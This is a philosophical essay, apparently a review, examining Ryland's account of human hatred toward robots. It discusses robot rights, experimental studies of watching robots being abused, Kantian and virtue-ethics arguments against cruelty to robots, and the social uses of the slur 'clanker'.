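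Ryland's claim that people have enormous power over robots also seems to conflict with her earlier account of hatred, in which haters typically feel powerless. Both can be true, since people often feel helpless in front of things they could easily destroy. If anything, this makes her worry more convincing, because someone who has power over a robot but believes he is its potential victim could think of smashing it as self-defence and might see no reason to hold back.

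Neither reason shows that hatred *itself* wrongs anyone. Ryland says hatred could wrong robots "by leaving them at risk of mistreatment, exploitation, etc.", so the wrong seems to lie in the risk. Suppose a woman secretly hates her neighbour but is always polite to him and would never act on her feelings. If she wrongs him, it can't be by putting him at risk. One could argue that she wrongs him anyway, because he is entitled not to have someone next door hoping for his ruin, and he would probably feel wronged if he found out. Ryland doesn't argue for this, and it would be harder to defend for a robot that had no idea what anyone thought of it.

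If what matters is risk, hatred wrongs a robot only when it makes mistreatment more likely, and even then the mistreatment seems to be the greater wrong. Anthropic's rule makes a similar distinction, forbidding cruel behaviour without restricting what users feel. Ryland's position would be only slightly weaker if she claimed just that hatred makes people more likely to wrong robots. But indifference does that too, and a robot that could suffer might be at greater risk from owners who found it convenient to ignore its suffering than from owners who hated it.

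### Being like a person

Ryland's third reason concerns robot rights, by which she means claims that others have a duty to respect, such as a claim to privacy. Her argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- If a robot is sufficiently person-like, it is morally considerable and ought to have rights.
- When robots are sufficiently person-like, people can see them as inherently hateworthy and seek to destroy them.
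- So the condition that entitles a robot to rights also puts it at risk of the treatment that rights should protect it from.

Ryland exaggerates when she says that all existing work in favour of robot rights relies on the first premise. Her footnote explains that Danaher would settle for a robot that behaved like an animal. But several of the philosophers she quotes connect rights with human-level reasoning, consciousness or autonomy, and she agrees with them.

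For the second premise, Ryland draws on Kate Manne's *Humanism: A Critique* (2016). Manne challenges the common explanation that people commit atrocities because they see their victims as less than human. She argues that in at least some cases the victims must have seemed "human, all too human". When resources or social positions are scarce, or when ideals clash, another person's human capacities can make her seem threatening "in ways only a human being can be". A rat, for instance, can't take someone's promotion or expose him as a liar. Manne is writing about humans, but Ryland extends the idea to robots with reason, emotions and skills like ours, which she thinks could also seem threatening because of what they share with us.

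The extension is plausible for some threats but not for others. If people believed a robot could scheme, it could frighten them in the way Manne describes. Ryland's example of job losses is worse, because a conveyor belt can put people out of work without being at all like a person.

A more serious problem is that "person-like" means different things in the two premises. In the argument about rights, it refers to inner capacities such as reason and emotion. In the argument about hatred, Ryland also counts a robot as person-like for its "appearance, behaviour, attributes, or skill-set". The features that make a robot disturbing need not be the ones that would give it rights. A mindless sex robot with warm synthetic skin may disturb people because it looks human, yet have no claim to rights, while a conscious computer in a plain metal box might deserve rights and disturb nobody.

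Robots also don't have to look human to attract hostility, as the reactions to robot dogs and box-shaped delivery robots show. Ryland can answer that being person-like is one way to attract hatred and needn't be the only one. This is true, but it weakens her conclusion, because robots with and without rights could then both be hated, and being a person would no longer be what put robots with rights at special risk.

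Ryland could repair the argument by making both premises about robots' minds. If a robot really could reason and feel, it would have a claim to rights, and people who recognised this might fear or resent it as a rival. The second premise would then be a prediction that people become more hostile to robots when they think robots have minds. She cites a 2019 ZDNet report headlined "People hate competent robots, says study", which seems to give this prediction some support, but she uses it only to show that journalists talk about hating robots.

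### What the experiments found

Experiments on the abuse of robots mostly suggest the opposite. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed 201 online participants one of three videos of people mistreating a robot, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot so that it kept falling over. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid.

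Participants rated the spider robot as less human-like than the other two, and those who watched it reported less anger, with an average of 3.04, compared with 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Participants found the two-legged robot the eeriest, but software that tracked their faces through their webcams detected the most anger in the people watching it. If eeriness led to hatred, as Ryland suggests it can, they might have minded less when someone kicked that robot.

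Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, analysed what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of participants and kinds of video. They found that people who had watched the two more human-like robots were more willing to accept the robot as, for example, a "buddy". Among participants who cared relatively more about tradition, authority and loyalty, those who saw the spider consistently opposed legal protection for the robot, while roughly 40% of those who saw one of the other robots supported some form of it.

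The videos differed in more than the robots' appearance. In the spider video, people took a machine apart, which some participants assumed was a test, while in the other two, people knocked a robot about and laughed at it. Some of the extra anger may have been a reaction to bullying, regardless of the robot's appearance. The experiment also measured how onlookers felt about abuse, not why anyone commits it, and most people could sympathise with a human-like robot even if a few were enraged by it.

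Earlier work comes closer to studying people who abuse robots. Yang and colleagues summarise experiments by Christoph Bartneck and others in which people were less ready to destroy a robot if it seemed intelligent, and less willing to switch one off if it seemed intelligent and agreeable. These results suggest that people mistreat robots more easily when they see little mind in them, which is closer to the explanation Manne criticises than to her own.

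Ryland could reply that Manne's claim is about people competing for something they value, and that nobody in these studies was competing with the robot. A better test would have people compete with robots for a reward, and vary how intelligent and emotional the robots seemed. The idea of a conscious robot both reassured and worried De Freitas and colleagues' participants, which hints at the ambivalence Ryland would expect. Without stronger evidence, though, it looks as if robots that seem to have minds would usually be safer from abuse than robots that don't.

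### What advocates of robot rights could learn

Ryland thinks hatred doesn't justify denying robots rights, and she compares doing so to racism. She also treats the conditions for having rights as discovered rather than invented. On that view, hatred can't take away a robot's rights, but it can stop people from recognising them. She thinks advocates could use her account of hatred in two ways.

First, it could help advocates of robot rights to expose bias. If people oppose robot rights partly because they find robots eerie or threatening, advocates could challenge those reactions before anyone has to decide which robots have rights. This seems sensible, and it doesn't depend on her claim that the same condition leads to both rights and hatred. But advocates would have to be careful about whom they accused of bias. Suleyman opposes rights for AI because he thinks AIs feel nothing and would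 be hard to control if they believed they had feelings. He could be wrong about both without being prejudiced, and showing that other people find robots creepy wouldn't refute either claim.

Second, hatred could show advocates which protections robots would need. Ryland suggests protection from destruction and from forced labour in dangerous environments. Studying what haters do is a reasonable way to find threats, but it doesn't show how much each one would harm a robot. For example, being smashed might matter less to a robot with a backup of its memories than to a human, and having its memories erased might matter more.

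Advocates who looked only at hatred would also miss how neglect could harm robots. If Coeckelbergh is right that robots need power and updates, an owner could harm one by losing interest in it. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether AI systems that definitely had subjective experience should have such protections, including maintenance and access to energy. Only 49% of the public and 35% of the AI researchers were in favour.

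## What hating a robot shows about the hater and does to other people

Ryland's reasons for caring about hatred of robots concern the robots themselves or our understanding of relationships with them, not the hater's character. She concedes that if robots are like toasters, "it does not matter if I hate a robot". In a footnote she says some fears about robots could be legitimate if people and robots came into conflict over resources or opportunities, but she leaves the question of whether hatred itself is legitimate to another paper.

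The concession concedes too much, because it assumes that hatred can be bad only by wronging its target. Suppose a man shouts racist abuse through the letterbox of a house that he doesn't know is empty. He wrongs nobody inside, but few people would call his behaviour morally uninteresting. The toaster example makes the concession seem more plausible than it is, since hardly anyone could hate a toaster in Ryland's technical sense. Friends would worry about someone who really thought his toaster was wicked and longed for it to suffer. Ryland's conclusion allows for other reasons why hatred matters, because she says that it matters "at least partly" for its effects on the robot.

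### Cruel habits

One such reason comes from Immanuel Kant, who thought that only rationally autonomous beings have moral status. In his view, a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work fails in no duty to the dog. But the man stifles his own humane feelings, and Kant thought that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people too. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, sets out the version that several writers on technology apply to robots:

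- If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly.
- People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly.
- So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

A "sentient-like" robot is one that looks and behaves as if it could feel. The argument is meant for people who think robots feel nothing, and it would give them a reason not to smash even a robot they owned. But it depends on its first premise, a causal claim, and Flattery knows of no study showing that mistreating robots leads people to mistreat humans.

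The philosopher Paula Sweeney objects that a habit of smashing robots needn't become a habit of hurting things that feel, because we believe that an animal's cries come from pain and a robot's don't. Flattery replies that our moral reactions often don't depend on such beliefs. In workshops run by the researcher Kate Darling, groups played with robot baby dinosaurs for about 45 minutes. When Darling later told them to destroy the dinosaurs, everyone refused, though they believed that the robots couldn't feel. If sympathy responds mainly to how a thing behaves, people who keep suppressing their sympathy for robots might end up with less for humans.

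The workshops show that robots can arouse sympathy, but not that suppressing sympathy weakens it. Flattery relies on comparisons to support that second claim. The American Psychological Association reported in 2020 that research had linked violent video games to more aggression and less empathy, but other studies find no such link, and nobody has established that the games cause real violence. Flattery thinks cruelty to animals is a closer comparison, since robots and animals both have bodies. Research connects such cruelty with violence towards people, but a lack of empathy could explain both. He answers that abusing animals would probably entrench that lack of empathy. This is plausible, but it is another causal claim that needs evidence.

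The Kantian argument applies better to the casual cruelty of someone who kicks a whimpering robot every day for fun than to the hatred of the man who thinks delivery robots are scouts for an uprising. Someone who already hates robots may have no sympathy for them to stifle. Hatred can also have a narrower target than callousness, since a woman can hate her former boss for years without treating other people more harshly.

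Even if the first premise is true, it doesn't follow that robots should have rights. Flattery points out that manufacturers could instead remove the danger to humans by making fewer robots that seem sentient. He thinks anyone who accepts the argument should prefer this unless there is a good reason to build such robots, for example in healthcare. So someone who is sure robots feel nothing has some reason to treat lifelike ones gently, but perhaps a better reason not to build them.

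### Vice without a victim

In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2020) tries to avoid the dispute about causes by drawing on virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character traits it expresses. He starts with a 2015 Boston Dynamics video in which a man kicks a robot dog to show that it can keep its balance. Many viewers felt sorry for the robot or called the kick cruel. Sparrow then imagines a man with two robot butlers, one black and one white. The man is polite to the white robot but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people will find this racist and wrong without needing to know how the man goes on to treat black people.

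Sparrow sees kindness to robots differently. He finds nothing to admire in an owner who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for walks and speaks to it gently. Part of his explanation is that failure matters less to vice than to virtue. Attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, but a hopelessly inept attempt to help makes us doubt that the person meant to help. He also argues that virtue requires what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which means understanding what is worth doing and how to do it. A wise person would know that a robot dog gains nothing from a pat. Cruelty doesn't require wisdom, so it can be real even when it is pointless. Sparrow allows that someone who reasonably mistook the robot for a real dog might be genuinely kind to it, and that a person who winces when somebody kicks a robot dog may be showing concern for dogs.

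The comparison with attempted murder doesn't cover people who are sure that a robot feels nothing. A would-be murderer believes that his victim can die, but these people aren't trying to hurt the robot, any more than an actor is trying to kill the man he stabs on stage. In their case, Sparrow has to rely on his other claim, that only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot. This is more convincing for a machine that screams than for a box on wheels. It also rests on intuitions, and Sparrow says he hasn't yet run an experiment to find out how many people share his.

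Sparrow doesn't discuss hatred as such, but his approach suits it well because Ryland defines hatred by what the hater wants and believes. The man who fears an uprising resembles the man at the letterbox. He bears real ill will towards beings he thinks have minds, even if they have none. His mistake may excuse some of his hostility, since people could reasonably want to stop a real uprising, but it doesn't excuse his wish to see the robots suffer when he has nothing to gain from it.

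Someone who is sure that robots feel nothing probably can't hate them in this way, because he can't believe they are malicious. But he can still abuse a robot because it resembles people he hates, as the owner of the butlers does. His certainty that robots feel nothing doesn't excuse the abuse, because his real hatred is for those people.

Some hostility to robots isn't vicious. In Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?*, Sparrow discusses a woman in Brisbane who kicked a dog-shaped robot in the head on a night out. He suggests that occasional hostility to robots in public places may be a sign of a healthy democracy, given the growing use of such machines for spying and policing. Carolyn Marvin, the retired professor who blocked delivery robots on behalf of human workers, seems to have shown a virtue. Ryland's footnote about legitimate fears also supports this view. But while a legitimate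 fear of robots is a reason to resist them, it isn't a reason to want them to suffer.

### When someone loves the robot

Hating a robot can also lead someone to hurt the people who care about it. The legal scholar Mamak imagines a woman, Inga, who has lived with a robot, Otto, for 40 years. She treats him as her partner, although she knows he has no inner life. A guest kicks Otto to pieces in front of her, and the police conclude that nothing happened under criminal law. Mamak thinks the law should protect robots that people love as Inga loves Otto.

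Sweeney disagrees. If someone destroyed a manuscript Inga had devoted her life to, the loss would devastate her, but her love wouldn't entitle the manuscript to special protection. A law that protected only beloved robots would also leave unloved ones open to mistreatment, and nobody would accept such a rule for humans or animals.

However, Sweeney thinks that destroying Otto could count as a hate crime against Inga. In the United Kingdom, hate crimes are offences motivated by hostility based on characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. If people with robot partners became a legally protected minority, and the guest attacked Otto because he despised such people, his act could count as a hate crime even if Otto had no rights of his own.

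Oravec wants to use "hate crime" to identify antipathy towards robots, but for Sweeney a hate crime requires prejudice against people. So by Sweeney's definition, a guest who hated robots but had nothing against the people who love them would not commit a hate crime, though Inga's loss would be just as great. Sweeney also thinks other people should acknowledge grief like Inga's, which a friend could make worse by offering to buy a newer model. Someone who is sure robots feel nothing can accept all of this, because Inga's grief doesn't depend on what Otto felt.

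### The slur "clanker"

The word "clanker", an insult for robots and AI systems, shows how hard it can be to tell hostility to machines from hostility to people. It comes from Star Wars, and Axios' *Clankers* traces it to the 2005 video game *Republic Commando*. It became popular on TikTok and Instagram in summer 2025. Michigan Public's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025) describes a video of a couple shouting it at a delivery robot as they drive past. US senator Ruben Gallego used it to promote a bill to help callers reach a human being instead of a machine. Much of this is hatred only in the sense of dislike, as in Ryland's example of hating garlic.

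Other jokes with the word imitate racism. In July 2025 Harrison Stewart, a 19-year-old Black TikTok creator, played a father in 2044 who confronts his daughter's robot boyfriend and calls him a "dirty clanker". His clanker videos drew millions of views, but in August he said he would stop making them, according to AI News' *The AI Slur ‘Clanker’ Has Become a Cover for Racist TikTok Skits* (2025). Another Black creator, quoted by the Daily Dot, called the trend "stealth racism" and objected especially to white women who dressed up as characters from the pre-Civil War South.

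Critics say such jokes rehearse bigotry. Student Life's *Clanker* (2025) argues that the skits "don't parody racism; they perform it", because they put a robot in the place of people who suffer real discrimination. Salon (2025) quotes a social media user who called the word "clanker" "an excuse for white people to almost say slurs".

In *Clanker*, the software developer Ronacher (2026) defends the word "clanker" because it keeps a useful distance from machines. He prefers it to "agent", which suggests that an AI tool can take the blame for what its users do with it. He sees racism as something humans do to other humans, and thinks comparing it with insults to a machine risks devaluing the victims of racism. But he concedes that some skits use robots to replay slavery and segregation, and he says the word will become impossible to defend if people come to associate it mainly with such skits.

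The US broadcaster NPR interviewed the linguist Adam Aleksic for the article that Michigan Public carried. He thinks the word reduces the distance between robots and humans, because it raises robots to the level of humans so that people can then dehumanise them. This is true of the skits, which depend on the robot having a girlfriend and a disapproving father-in-law. It is less true of Ronacher's usage, because he compares it to calling a car a "shitbox", and nobody thinks that insult makes the car a person.

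On the Kantian argument, the jokes are bad if they make people more willing to use real slurs. Mütt (2026), in *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives*, studied arguments about such words in the press and on Reddit, and found that some people feared this. But a study of what people say about the words can't show whether the fear is justified. Mütt also found people who argued, much as Sparrow might, that using these words degrades the speaker even if it harms nobody else. Most arguments in the discussions drew substantial replies, but this one rarely did.

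However, Stewart may have been making fun of the father, and playing a bigot doesn't make someone a bigot. On Sparrow's approach, much depends on what people enjoy about the joke. Someone who likes the skits because they are the nearest he can get to shouting a racial slur resembles the owner of the butlers, while someone who laughs at the father does not. Both may watch the same video, so enjoying clanker jokes is weak evidence of bad character.

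Many of the Reddit users whom Mütt studied argued that "clanker" can't be a slur because AI can't be harmed. This answers the complaint that the word wrongs robots, but not the complaint that it hurts people. Reddit users compared two similar insults, "wireback" and "tinskin", with "wetback" and "redskin", which are slurs against Mexicans and Native Americans. People who have heard the originals may find the new versions painful. Some insults for machines are also now used against humans. "Cogsucker" first referred to AI itself, but Mütt found that it now mostly refers to people who have relationships with AI, and they can be hurt by it.
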